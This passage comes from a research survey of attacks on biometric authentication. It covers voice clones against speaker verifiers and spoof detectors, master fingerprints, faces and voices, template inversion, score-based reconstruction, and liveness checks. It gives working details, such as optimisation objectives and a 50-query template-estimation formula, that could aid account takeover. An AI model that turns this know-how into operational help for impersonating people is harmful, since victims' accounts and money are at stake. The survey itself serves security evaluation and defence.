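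The paper's headline figure, a success rate of up to 99%, comes from six attempts against the weakest pairing, which includes the detector MCG and has a *p* of about 57%. In an appendix, Kassis and Hengartner list MCG among five detectors they consider unsuitable for practical use because ordinary noise disrupts them. Noise alone raised the share of clones MCG accepted from 1.9% to 18%. The 99% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the attack would succeed against a well-protected bank.

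The paper's text also wrongly calls RawDarts with Amazon's verifier the strongest combination. Attacks on it succeed 15.55% of the time after six attempts, but three other combinations in the paper's table have lower success rates. The lowest is 9.55%, for Amazon's verifier with a detector called LCNN. With the wav2vec detector, the most robust on its own, the success rate after six attempts ranges from 16% to 43%, depending on the verifier.

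Combining the checks helped more than their separate results suggest. RawDarts accepted 15.8% of the altered clones and Amazon's verifier accepted 65.3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 8.9% of attempts would have passed all three checks, but only 2.8% did. The verifier must often have rejected the clips that RawDarts accepted.

### What the press figures for Amazon mean

The University of Waterloo's press release on the attack, *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, reports a success rate against Amazon Connect's voice authentication of 10% in one four-second attempt and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. The paper gives no such figures for Amazon's service as deployed. Its closest results are for Amazon's verifier combined with AASIST-L, a detector from academic research. Against that combination, the attack's success rate was about 9.8% in one attempt and 46.2%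 after six, which would take 24 seconds.

Amazon's service had no spoof detector at the time, and its verifier accepted 69.15% of the plain clones and 65.3% of the altered ones in a single attempt. The press figures thus appear to describe a system that the researchers assembled, and the real service was easier to fool. An attacker did not need the new method, which slightly lowered the chance of success. The exact rates depend on the threshold, which Kassis and Hengartner set themselves at an equal error rate of 6.45%. Amazon added a spoof detector after the two reported their findings, but they did not test it, and Amazon later withdrew the service.

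### A harder test for detectors

The 2019 recordings came from the ASVspoof challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2015. Teams build spoof detectors, and the organisers test them on recordings that the teams could not use in training. Earlier editions used studio-quality speech from about 100 people. The fifth edition used speech from almost 2,000 people who had recorded audiobooks on their own equipment.

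The organisers also made the attacks stronger, according to their first summary of the results, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024). Contributors tuned their cloning programs against substitute verifiers and detectors before producing the test clips. The main test contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fake ones. The fakes came from 16 kinds of attack, none of which appeared in the training data.

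| Detector | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| AASIST, an established design | 29.12% |
| Best entry that used only the supplied training data | 8.61% |
| Best entry that could use outside data | 2.59% |

AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.83% on the 2019 recordings, so the older test had made detectors look far better than they were. But the best entries regained most of the lost accuracy. They used networks pretrained on very large collections of ordinary speech, as did the robust detector in the 2023 study.

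The competition also tested verifiers and detectors together, using an error score that combined refused customers, accepted strangers and accepted clones. A verifier without a detector scored 0.69, and the best combination scored 0.08 (lower is better). Another leading entry had a rate of 4.32% for all three errors when its two thresholds were set to make them equal. These results are some of the strongest evidence in favour of spoof detectors, because the test covered the whole decision to accept or refuse a speaker and included attacks designed to defeat the detectors.

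An equal error rate can still mislead, because the organisers calculate it with a threshold chosen after they know the right answers. A bank has to choose in advance. To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues used the cost

C = 1.9 · (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fake speech accepted)

The weight of 1.9 comes from assuming that one call in 20 is fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine caller. The winning detector had a cost of 0.075 at the ideal threshold, but a cost of 1 at the threshold the organisers had fixed beforehand, about −0.64. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, so at the fixed threshold it accepted every recording, real or fake. A simple rescaling of the scores largely solves the problem, but an operator has to know to do it.

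ASVspoof 5 is limited evidence about bank calls because all its speech is English and comes from people reading aloud. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) says the organisers have not fully disclosed how some of the attacks work, which makes the results harder to reproduce.

### Malacopula: tuning a clone to the verifier

Seven of the 16 attacks combined a clone with an adversarial filter. One filter, Malafide, targets spoof detectors. Another, Malacopula, makes a clone match the victim's template more closely. Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, describe how they choose the filter *M* for a clone *x* and the victim's template *t*, by minimising

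1 − cos( F(M(x)), t )

An ordinary audio filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies that the speech already contains. Malacopula also filters higher powers of the signal, which contain new frequencies. Squaring a pure tone of 200 hertz, for example, produces one of 400 hertz. The new frequencies give the optimiser more ways to change how the voice sounds. Each filter is tuned to one victim and one cloning method, but the attacker can reuse it on any sentence.

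The team optimised the filters on one verifier, used a second to choose the best version and tested the result on a third. All three became more vulnerable to clones, so the attack transferred to some extent, though the verifier used for optimisation was affected most. But the filters damage the speech. An automatic estimate of sound quality on a five-point scale fell from typical values of about 3 or 4 to between 1 and 2. For 11 of the 13 cloning methods, AASIST detected filtered clones at least as well as unfiltered ones.

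An attacker facing both checks could therefore lose more at the detector than they gain at the verifier. Todisco and colleagues warn, however, that their test used clean recordings, and that the distortion might pass for background noise in a noisy call. The ASVspoof 5 results give this warning some support. Among entries trained only on the supplied data, Malacopula usually made clones somewhat harder to detect, although the best detector in that group did better against filtered clones than unfiltered ones.

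### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar voices

After the competition, four of the top five teams agreed to run their detectors on recordings from other sources. Each additional test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings.

| Source of the recordings | Lowest equal error rate | Highest equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.27% | 26.63% |
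| ASVspoof 2021, telephone transmission | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 10.63% | 14.87% |
| Politicians and celebrities, from the internet | 6.85% | 14.71% |

These detectors handled many recent clones but made several times as many errors on much older ones. This suggests that they had learned to tell real from fake only in one collection of recordings. If the quality of the fakes were the main problem, the oldest recordings should have been the easiest.

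Developers train a detector of cloned speech by showing it genuine speech and the output of some known cloning programs, and adjusting it until it separates the two. The detector can rely on any difference between them, even one that has little to do with cloning in general. If all the programs in the training data use similar vocoders, it can succeed by learning the traces those vocoders leave. It will then tend to accept a clone from a new program that leaves different traces.

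In ASVspoof 5, the hardest attack to catch for detectors trained only on the supplied data came from an old program that joins short pieces of recorded human speech. Two modern programs that copy a voice from a brief sample were the easiest to catch. The old program's output is largely real speech, so it probably lacks the traces the detectors had learned to detect. Its attack was among the easiest to catch for detectors that used outside data.

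Hong and colleagues found an even larger gap with a detector trained on speech from the three cloning programs they had used against the verifier. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers with the same programs, and 24.84% on clips from eight programs that were not in its training data. The second test contained only 326 clips, so the true rate could be several percentage points higher or lower. Many of the errors involved programs that generate speech by gradually removing noise, a method called diffusion. These programs can produce natural rhythm and breathing, and the traces they leave differ from those of the older methods in the training data.

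Training detectors on more varied data helps, but only up to a point. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on several combinations of ASVspoof recordings and tested it on 14 collections. The best combination had an average equal error rate of 11%, ranging from under 2% to almost 26% across the collections. Real calls can also contain traces that resemble those of a clone, because some newer compression methods rebuild the sound with a neural network.

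Detectors do much better when their developers can anticipate the conditions. Developers can simulate noise and compression, but not a cloning program that does not yet exist. In Hong and colleagues' tests, loud background noise raised a detector's error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy speech lowered it to 2.55%. Common forms of audio compression made almost no difference. Although trained on Mandarin, the detector had error rates of only 3.48% and 4.59% on two collections of English fakes.

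Even on familiar fakes, a detector with the best ASVspoof 5 error rate, 2.59%, would wrongly flag about 259 of the 10,000 genuine callers a bank's call centre might get in a day. If one more caller used a cloned voice, the detector would probably catch the clone, but more than 99% of the alarms would be for real customers. The bank therefore needs another way to check the people it flags, or it has to loosen the detector's threshold, which lets more clones through.

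## Can an attacker succeed without the victim's face, voice or fingerprint?

An attacker needs a recording or photograph of the victim to clone their voice or print a mask of their face. Without one, the attacker can try a master sample, which is a fingerprint, face or voice designed to match as many people as possible. To target a particular account, the attacker can instead try to reconstruct a matching sample from a stolen template or the match scores the system returns.

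### Why small fingerprint sensors are easier to fool

Fingerprint software commonly compares minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. A phone's small sensor captures only part of the print and therefore fewer minutiae, which makes a chance match between two people more likely. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* reports 92 potential master prints per 800 partial prints, but only one per 800 full prints.

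Users rarely touch the sensor in exactly the same place. The phone therefore stores several partial prints at enrolment and unlocks if any one of them matches, which gives an attacker several chances with every touch. Suppose he tries *k* ordinary fingerprints against *m* stored templates. Each comparison fails with probability 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is

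1 − (1 − FMR)ᵏᵐ

At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and with 12 stored prints, one ordinary fingerprint has about a 1.2% chance of unlocking the phone, and five have about a 5.8% chance. If the owner has enrolled two fingers with 12 prints each, five attempts have an 11.3% chance. A master print increases the risk only if its success rate is clearly higher than these.

### MasterPrints and DeepMasterPrints

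Roy, Memon and Ross showed in *MasterPrint* (2017) that one partial fingerprint can match those of many people. They compared every partial print in a collection with all the others and picked the ones that matched most often. They also made artificial prints by changing the minutiae step by step to increase the number of matches. Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes their result that, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, a single MasterPrint matched 1.4% of the partial prints but 10.6% of the people, because each person had 12 prints on file. If the 12 comparisons were independent, a 1.4% chance of matching each print would give 15.6%. The actual figure is lower, probably because prints of the same finger overlap and tend to match or fail together.

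According to the same article's headline, up to 65% of phones were at risk "in theory". That figure came from partial prints cropped from scans of full fingerprints. On prints from a capacitive sensor, the kind used in phones, five MasterPrints matched about 26% of users.

These artificial MasterPrints were lists of minutiae, which nobody can press against a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, produced complete images instead. They trained a generator *G*, a network like the one that designed the later eyeglass frames, to turn 100 random numbers *z* into a realistic partial fingerprint. They then looked for the *z* that matched the most people:

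M(z) = number of people with at least one stored print *t* for which S(G(z), t) ≥ τ

This count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the researchers used an evolutionary search, which generates a batch of candidates, keeps the best and learns which of the 100 numbers should change together. Each search ran for three days on prints from half of the 720 people in a collection, and they tested the result on prints from the other half.

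Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, used similar searches to find better lists of minutiae. The table shows the share of people matched on the capacitive prints, with 12 stored prints per person. For the 2017 method, it uses the figures that Bontrager and colleagues report, which differ somewhat from those above.

| What the attacker tries | FMR 1 in 10,000 | FMR 1 in 1,000 | FMR 1 in 100 |
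|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary print (formula) | 0.12% | 1.2% | 11% |
| One MasterPrint, 2017 method | 1.88% | 6.60% | 33.40% |
| One DeepMasterPrint | 1.11% | 22.50% | 76.67% |
| Five ordinary prints (formula) | 0.6% | 5.8% | 45% |
| Five MasterPrints, 2017 method | 6.88% | 30.69% | 77.92% |
| Five MasterPrints, best 2018 search | 17.50% | 47% | about 95% |

The optimised prints beat the baseline at every setting. The most striking percentages come from a false match rate of 1 in 100, which Bontrager and colleagues think no real system is likely to use. At 1 in 10,000, their DeepMasterPrint matched only four of the 360 people tested. The researchers consider that setting too inconvenient for phones, but NIST requires it for government services.

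Storing fewer prints reduces the risk. Roy and colleagues tested a second collection at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Five master prints matched 11% of users when one print was stored per finger and 34% when eight were stored. In *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) later proposed a way to choose automatically which prints to keep.

An attacker who doesn't have the phone's matching software has to optimise a print for another program and hope it also works on the phone. Bontrager and colleagues optimised their prints for one commercial program and tried them on two others. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the print based on capacitive images matched 2.78% and 3.61% of people. With 12 stored prints per person, an ordinary fingerprint would already match about 1.2% of people, so the optimised print matched two to three times as many. The paper's claim that it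 performed about 30 times better than an average fingerprint on one of these programs is based on the false match rate for a single stored print. A print based on inked fingerprints was less consistent, matching 23.06% of people on one program and 0.83% on the other.

All of these tests compared data files. The researchers did not make an artificial finger or try to unlock a phone.

### Do master faces exist?

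Master faces depend on how the recognition network arranges its templates, since a camera captures the whole face and leaves no partial samples to exploit. If the network places many people's templates in one region, a face in the middle of that region may match many of them. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues suggest in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) that master faces come from such regions. They also simulated showing master faces to a camera and found that the faces mostly kept their ability to match.

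Master faces are made in a similar way to DeepMasterPrints, but with a generator of realistic faces instead of fingerprints. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) reports that this took less than a day on an ordinary PC, and that the faces worked on unfamiliar data or systems "in some cases". Another team, Shmelkin and colleagues, reported in 2021 that a single face could match 17% to 22% of the people in a test at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

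In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) objected that these experiments had used older networks and small test sets, and had mostly tested each master face on the network it was designed for. They tested the published master faces from both groups on six newer networks, including ArcFace, with three larger collections of photographs. At the same false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people.

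The master faces did no better than an ordinary face would. Terhörst and colleagues counted a person as matched if any of their photographs matched, and two of the collections have about 13 photographs per person. By the baseline formula, an ordinary face would match 1.3% of people with 13 photographs each, which is more than any master face achieved. The attack failed even on a collection whose photographs had been used to design the master faces, so changing the network seems to have mattered more than changing the people.

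Terhörst and colleagues add a geometric argument for why master faces should become weaker as networks improve. If a network separated everyone perfectly, no two people's templates would lie within the matching distance *r* of each other. A master face could then match only as many people as fit within *r* of its own template without matching one another. The researchers estimate that this number grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions, while the number of people who fit in the whole space grows exponentially. With templates of hundreds of numbers, the share that one face could match is close to zero. However, the researchers calculated exact values only for three to ten dimensions and extrapolated the rest, and no real network separates people perfectly.

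The evidence favours the sceptics. A master face can work well on the network it was designed for, but the published ones pose no special threat to newer networks. The 2020 work proposed optimising a master face on several networks at once to make the attack more general, but this remains untested with recent networks.

### Master voices

Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, looked for a voice that would match many strangers. They started with a recording *w* and changed it to raise its average similarity to the stored templates of 1,000 people:

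(1 / nm) Σ S(F(w), tᵤᵢ), over *n* templates for each of *m* people

They optimised each recording for one sex and tested it on 1,000 other people. When they had a full copy of the VGGVox network, a recording with added noise matched on average 69% of women and 38% of men, compared with 2.4% and 0.4% for the unaltered recordings. The researchers could not explain why women were so much more vulnerable.

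The threshold allowed a false match rate of 1%, a hundred times NIST's limit. The verifier still rejected genuine speakers about 23% of the time, so it was much weaker than the best current ones.

In a second method, Marras and colleagues generated the speech with a voice-cloning program, and their search changed only the numbers that describe the speaker. The table shows, for four networks, the share of women matched by master voices designed on VGGVox. The threshold is somewhat looser than before.

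| Network tested | Ordinary recording | Master voice with added noise | Ordinary cloned voice | Master voice from cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGVox | 4.7% | 89.6% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| ResNet 50 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Thin ResNet | 4.6% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 14.1% |
| x-vector | 3.5% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 16.8% |

The added noise exploited peculiarities of VGGVox and was almost useless against other networks. The cloned master voices were weaker on VGGVox but transferred better, probably because the search had changed the voice itself. For men, they transferred poorly, and on x-vector they did worse than ordinary cloned voices. Master voices generalise somewhat better than master faces did. However, the tests used older networks and simulated playback instead of a real loudspeaker.

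### Turning a stolen template back into a face

A thief who steals a template cannot show a list of numbers to a camera. Template inversion solves this problem with a network *R* that turns a template back into a picture. To train it, the attacker runs a large set of public photographs *x* through the recognition model *F*, which gives him pairs of photographs and templates. He then adjusts *R* so that each rebuilt face x̂ = R(F(x)) is close to the original. A typical training objective is to minimise

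λ₁ ‖x − x̂‖₁ + λ₂ (1 − cos(F(x), F(x̂)))

The first term compares pixels, and the second compares templates. The system checks only whether the templates match, so a rebuilt face can get past it without looking much like the victim.

*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) used two tests that later work has often reused. One compares the rebuilt face with the photograph the stolen template was made from, and the other with a different photograph of the same person. The second is harder to pass and shows whether the rebuilt face would also work at another organisation that holds a different picture.

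*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists results from attacks that obtained templates from a model without access to its internals. Three of these attacks succeeded 94% to 98% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, and another succeeded 73% of the time at 1 in 10,000. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) reports that rebuilt faces can also fool a recognition system other than the one that produced the template. It also reports that more accurate recognition models are more vulnerable. A likely reason is that a template that identifies a person more precisely gives the inversion network more information about the face.

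### Hill climbing on match scores

An attacker without the victim's template can still learn about it from match scores. In hill climbing, he submits a face, makes a small change and submits it again. If the score rises, he keeps the change, and he repeats this until the system accepts the face. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) showed that this kind of feedback is enough to recover recognisable faces without access to templates or the model's design. Less precise scores may not help much. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) reports that an evolutionary search still worked when the system rounded its scores.

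The obstacle is the number of attempts these attacks need. Kim and colleagues list earlier score-based attacks on face recognition that needed between 4,000 and 50,000 queries. When they limited three of these methods to 100 queries, the success rate fell to about 1%, even at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

### *Scores Know Bob's Voice*

Searching raw audio is slow for the same reason. FakeBob had to estimate from scores which way to change all 48,000 values in three seconds of speech, and it tested only 25 random directions per round. With *k* random directions in a space of *n* dimensions, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true gradient is typically about

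1 / √(1 + n/k)

For *n* = 48,000 and *k* = 25, this is about 0.02, so each step moves almost entirely sideways. For *n* = 512, the size of many templates, it is about 0.22. Searching among templates would therefore be much faster, but the attacker would need a way to turn each template into speech.

Hwang and colleagues supplied this in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, published in March 2026. They call it an inverse model because it reverses the work of a speaker verifier. Ordinary voice-cloning programs do not reproduce templates accurately enough. When the researchers passed voices through three of them and computed new templates from the output, the scores against the originals were more like those for two different people than those for the same person.

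They therefore retrained one of these programs, YourTTS, on public recordings. For each recording *vᵢ*, it received the template F(vᵢ) and produced an artificial recording *ṽᵢ*. The program always spoke the same fixed text, so the researchers needed no transcripts and training could concentrate on the voice. They minimised

λ₁ · (1/N) Σ (1 − cos(F(vᵢ), F(ṽᵢ))) + λ₂ · (1/N²) Σ |Sᵢⱼ − S̃ᵢⱼ|

The first term makes each artificial voice match its original. In the second, *Sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between two original voices and *S̃ᵢⱼ* is the similarity between their artificial versions, so the program learns to preserve how alike different people sound. This keeps the program from fitting only the attacker's own verifier. On TitaNet, a verifier from NVIDIA, the attack succeeded 6% of the time without the second term and every time with both terms.

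The attacker can then use FakeBob's method of estimating gradients, but he changes the template he gives the inverse model rather than changing the sound directly. The table compares three searches on five verifiers that the attacker had not trained against, using 100 target recordings. The looser threshold is set at the equal error rate, and the stricter one minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates.

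| What the search changes | Looser threshold: success, average queries | Stricter threshold: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Raw audio | 100%, 6,300 | 100%, 13,600 |
| Voice description for ordinary YourTTS | 97%, 4,400 | 72.6%, 11,000 |
| Template for the inverse model | 100%, 300 | 100%, 800 |

The inverse model also makes a much faster attack possible, which needs no gradual search at all. The attacker submits 50 prepared recordings and notes the score *sᵢ* of each one against the victim's template. Good verifiers tend to agree on how similar any two voices are, so *sᵢ* is roughly the cosine between the victim's template *y* and the recording's template *xᵢ*, both as measured by the attacker's own verifier. If the 50 templates are at right angles to one another, each score gives one coordinate of *y*, and the best estimate is

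ŷ = Σ sᵢ xᵢ

The inverse model turns the estimated template *ŷ* into speech, which the attacker submits. Fifty scores are too few to determine every coordinate of a template that has hundreds, but the estimate only has to be close enough to pass the threshold.

| Verifier attacked | Success at the looser threshold | Success at the stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Redim-S | 91.65% | 59.83% |
| Redim-M | 85.47% | 44.33% |
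| SimAMResNet34 | 76.23% | 34.54% |
| SimAMResNet100 | 62.23% | 19.86% |
| TitaNet-L | 68.46% | 17.03% |

The headline figure of 91.65% is thus the best of ten results, and the average at the stricter threshold is about 35%. Hwang and colleagues compare their 50 queries with 10,000 or more for FakeBob, but FakeBob needed fewer queries on older systems, and its audio had to stay close to an original recording. The gradual searches in the earlier table offer a fairer comparison, with the inverse model reducing the number of queries by a factor of about 17 to 21.

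The attack also worked on two Chinese verifiers after the researchers trained a Chinese inverse model. They could not test it on commercial services because the major providers restricted such research and did not grant permission. They also did not test it against liveness checks. In a small trial, one spoof detector flagged the attack's speech less often than speech from ordinary YourTTS, but the researchers warn against generalizing from this result.

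### The same attack on faces

The 50-query method came from face recognition. *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (2024) used 100 scores to reconstruct a matching face, but its method worked badly at strict thresholds. Kim and colleagues investigated why. On an unfamiliar network, the rebuilt faces had an average cosine score of 0.33 with their targets, while a match required about 0.52 at a false match rate of one in a million. The average rose to 0.46 when the attacker and target used the same network, to 0.53 with perfect template inversion as well, and to 0.64 with a better choice of query faces.

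They reduced all three errors. They trained a more accurate inversion network and chose query faces along the 100 directions in which people's templates vary most, so that each score revealed more about the victim. They also corrected for differences between the two networks by having the target system compare the query faces with one another. If A is the matrix whose rows are the query templates, **s** the list of scores against the victim, and S the matrix of scores among the query faces, the estimate becomes

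ŷ = Aᵀ S⁻¹ **s**

The table shows how often each method succeeded on Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, with 100 queries per victim. Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 for law enforcement.

| Amazon's threshold | 2024 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (default) | 21.13% | 99.90% |
| 90 | 9.27% | 99.83% |
| 99 | 0.33% | 92.80% |

At a threshold of 99, the attack succeeded 95.24% and 96.87% of the time on two other collections of faces. Against three open networks that the attacker had not used, it succeeded between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time at a false match rate of one in a million. The rate was lowest for the network that differed most from the attacker's own in design and training. A very strict threshold therefore gives weak protection against an attacker who can read scores.

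Besides making the 100 queries, the attacker must compare the 100 query faces with one another, which takes 4,950 further comparisons. None of these involves the victim, and the attacker needs to make them only once for each system. The rebuilt faces also look unlike their targets, so a human reviewer might well reject them. Kim and colleagues submitted the faces as files and did not test whether they would pass in front of a camera.

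### How often do real systems give attackers what they need?

Master fingerprints require the least from the target system. They rely on a device storing several partial prints and allowing a few attempts before requiring a PIN. Many devices do both, so a stolen phone would often meet these conditions. The attacker would still have to make a physical copy of the print that the sensor accepts. Master faces and voices require a copy of the recognition model or a closely related one, which few companies provide.

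Score-based reconstruction needs 50 to several hundred scores from comparisons with one victim's template. Hwang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because cloud services return scores so that business customers can set their own thresholds, and these scores often reach the user's device. OWASP, a security organisation, included this kind of data exposure in its 2019 list of the ten main security risks for APIs. An attacker who controls the device that runs the comparison may also be able to read the score from its memory, and an employee with access to the raw results could see it.

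Neither team measured how many banks or apps expose scores. Kim and colleagues received every score because they called Amazon's service directly, whereas a thief would have to get scores from the bank's own login. An ordinary account lockout would also stop the 50 queries. But a bank that looks only for steadily improving attempts might miss the attack, because the attacker chooses all the queries in advance.

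Template inversion requires a breach but no failed logins. The attacker must obtain the template in a readable form and have access to the model that produced it, or to one similar enough for the rebuilt face to transfer. Kim and colleagues consider this a stronger assumption than access to scores.

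## Does liveness detection stop these attacks?

A fingerprint designed to match many people, or a face rebuilt from match scores, starts as a data file. When an attacker presents it to a sensor, many systems also run a liveness check. The best checks now catch almost every printed photograph, screen and silicone mask, though some other physical attacks still get through. They offer much less protection when an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds images directly into the system, and none when a blended photograph is already on file and the person at the camera is real.

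### What each check looks for

A liveness check measures a property that a living face or finger has and a copy usually lacks. Passive checks use only the picture, while active checks require the user to respond to a prompt.

The simplest passive checks use texture and reflection. Paper has a grain, a screen has a grid of pixels, and both reflect light differently from skin. Developers train a neural network on many pictures of live people and of copies to give each picture a liveness score. Like voice spoof detectors, the network can rely on any difference between the two sets, including the edge of a tablet or the fingers holding it.

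Some phones and access gates use extra sensors to detect fake faces. A depth sensor projects a pattern of infrared dots and measures how far each one shifts, or times how long light takes to return. A photograph fails this test because it is flat, but a mask can pass because it has the shape of a face. An infrared camera can help detect a face shown on a screen, which looks dark because most screens give off hardly any infrared light. It can also help distinguish skin from many inks and plastics, which reflect infrared light differently.

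Active checks test whether the face responds to something unpredictable. The app may ask the user to blink and turn their head in a random order, which a photograph can't do and an old recording is unlikely to match. Someone in a mask can still turn their head. Another method flashes a random series of colours on the phone's screen and checks that the light on the face changes in step and falls as it would on a solid head. Eight flashes in four possible colours give 65,536 different series, so a recording will almost never contain the right one. Strong daylight makes the colours harder to measure.

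In fingerprint checks, software can look for sweat pores, track how moisture spreads along the ridges, or check how the skin stretches under pressure. Some sensors measure the skin's electrical properties, and others use light or ultrasound to examine the tissue beneath the surface. To use a MasterPrint on a phone with such a check, a thief would need an artificial finger that imitates live skin as well as the ridge pattern.

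| What the attacker uses | What it would have to imitate |
|---|---|
| Printed photograph | Skin texture, depth, movement, changing reflections |
| Video on a screen | Skin texture, depth, infrared reflection, the right response to a prompt |
| Silicone or 3D-printed mask | The look of skin in visible and infrared light, natural facial movement |
| Patterned glasses, hat or face paint | Very little, because the wearer's own face supplies most cues |
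| Artificial fingerprint | Pores, moisture, stretch and electrical properties of skin |
| Injected video | The look and responses of a live person, but only as data |

Yang and colleagues stuck 3D-printed pieces to volunteers' faces, and commercial liveness services accepted most of them, possibly because the pieces covered only part of a live person's face.

### What the error rates measure

The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines separate error rates for the liveness check and for the system as a whole:

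- APCER = attacks of one type that the check accepts as live / all attacks of that type
- BPCER = genuine presentations that the check rejects as fake / all genuine presentations
- IAPAR = impostor attacks that the whole system accepts / all impostor attacks of that type

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate, BPCER for bona fide presentation classification error rate, and IAPAR for impostor attack presentation accept rate. Laboratories report missed attacks separately for each type of attack, because an average that includes a thousand easily detected photographs could hide one mask that always works. As with a match threshold, a stricter setting misses fewer attacks but rejects more genuine users.

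An attack counts towards the IAPAR only if it both matches the victim and passes as live. Yang and colleagues' printed pieces did both for 23 of 50 volunteers on one device, an IAPAR of 46%. A system can still be hard to enter when its liveness check has a high APCER, if the fakes that pass as live rarely match the victim.

The standard describes how to test and report, while certification schemes set the pass mark. A laboratory typically prepares several kinds of fake and tries each one many times. If all 150 attempts with one kind of mask fail, its true success rate could still be as high as 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The test also doesn't measure the success rate of kinds of mask that the laboratory did not make.

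The ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard does not cover injection attacks, which bypass the camera. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* calls it the established benchmark for attacks shown to the sensor, and notes that injection long lacked an equivalent. A bank that buys a liveness check certified to this standard has evidence about photographs and masks, but needs separate evidence about injection.

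### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

The largest public comparison is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), which tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine users. All the algorithms were passive and used ordinary colour images. The test did not cover depth sensors, infrared, flashing lights, prompted movements or injection attacks.

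The table shows the best results for detecting impersonation in single pictures. NIST named only the attacks that several developers could detect well.

| Attack | Attack pictures | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine pictures are rejected | Genuine pictures rejected when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
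| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Unnamed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Unnamed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Unnamed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% |

To miss only 1% of attempts using the last attack, an operator would have to turn away one genuine user in five, even with the best algorithm. The secrecy gives limited protection because all the attacks in the test were already public.

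These results make the field look better than it is, because each cell shows only the best of 82 entries. The best entry differs from row to row, but a bank normally buys one product. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small share of the algorithms detected attacks notably well. All of them did worse on photographs and screens, in some cases much worse, when the picture didn't show the edges of the photograph or screen or the hands holding it. Some had probably learned to detect a tablet frame, which an attacker can keep out of view.

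NIST also tested how well 27 algorithms detect people trying to hide their identity. The best of these missed 62% of type 4 attacks when it rejected 1% of genuine pictures, compared with 13% in the impersonation test.

Adding up the scores of four good algorithms worked better than using the best one alone on every impersonation attack. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single picture, but NIST had only 79 videos of impersonation attacks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

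A later test by the US Department of Homeland Security used real smartphones and covered 21 systems, 15 of them passive. The department kept the vendors anonymous, but ID R&D identified its own entry. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, the company's software missed no attacks. It kept rejections of genuine users within the 3% limit on both Android phones but exceeded the limit on an iPhone 14. One other passive system also caught every attack, but it exceeded the limit on all three phones. Because the same software can behave differently on another phone, it is worth checking which devices a certificate covers.

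According to *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations* (Grother, 2025), NIST planned to restart its liveness evaluation in the second half of 2025, with new data and more attention to genuine users who are rejected.

### A face reflected in glass

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, reported an attack on face matching, liveness detection and morph detection together. They adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion that uses glass to make a transparent figure appear among the actors. In their version, a tilted pane of glass stands between the camera and the attacker. A tablet shows the target's face, and the glass reflects it towards the camera, which records a mixture:

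captured image = (1 − R) · attacker's face + R · target's face

*R* is the share of light that the glass reflects. When *R* is about 9%, the target's picture has to be roughly ten times as bright as the attacker's face for the two to contribute equally. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the recognition model or any optimisation.

The experiment used faces on screens instead of live people. A laptop displayed the "attacker", a tablet displayed the target, and a phone filmed the mixture. The researchers did this for 100 people from an existing collection of photographs and varied the strength of the reflection during each video. One of their three liveness models estimates depth from an ordinary picture, but they did not use a dedicated depth sensor. They set each model to reject 1% of genuine faces.

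| Liveness model | Accepted as live, no reflection | Accepted as live, strong reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 96.27% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.80% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 87.60% |

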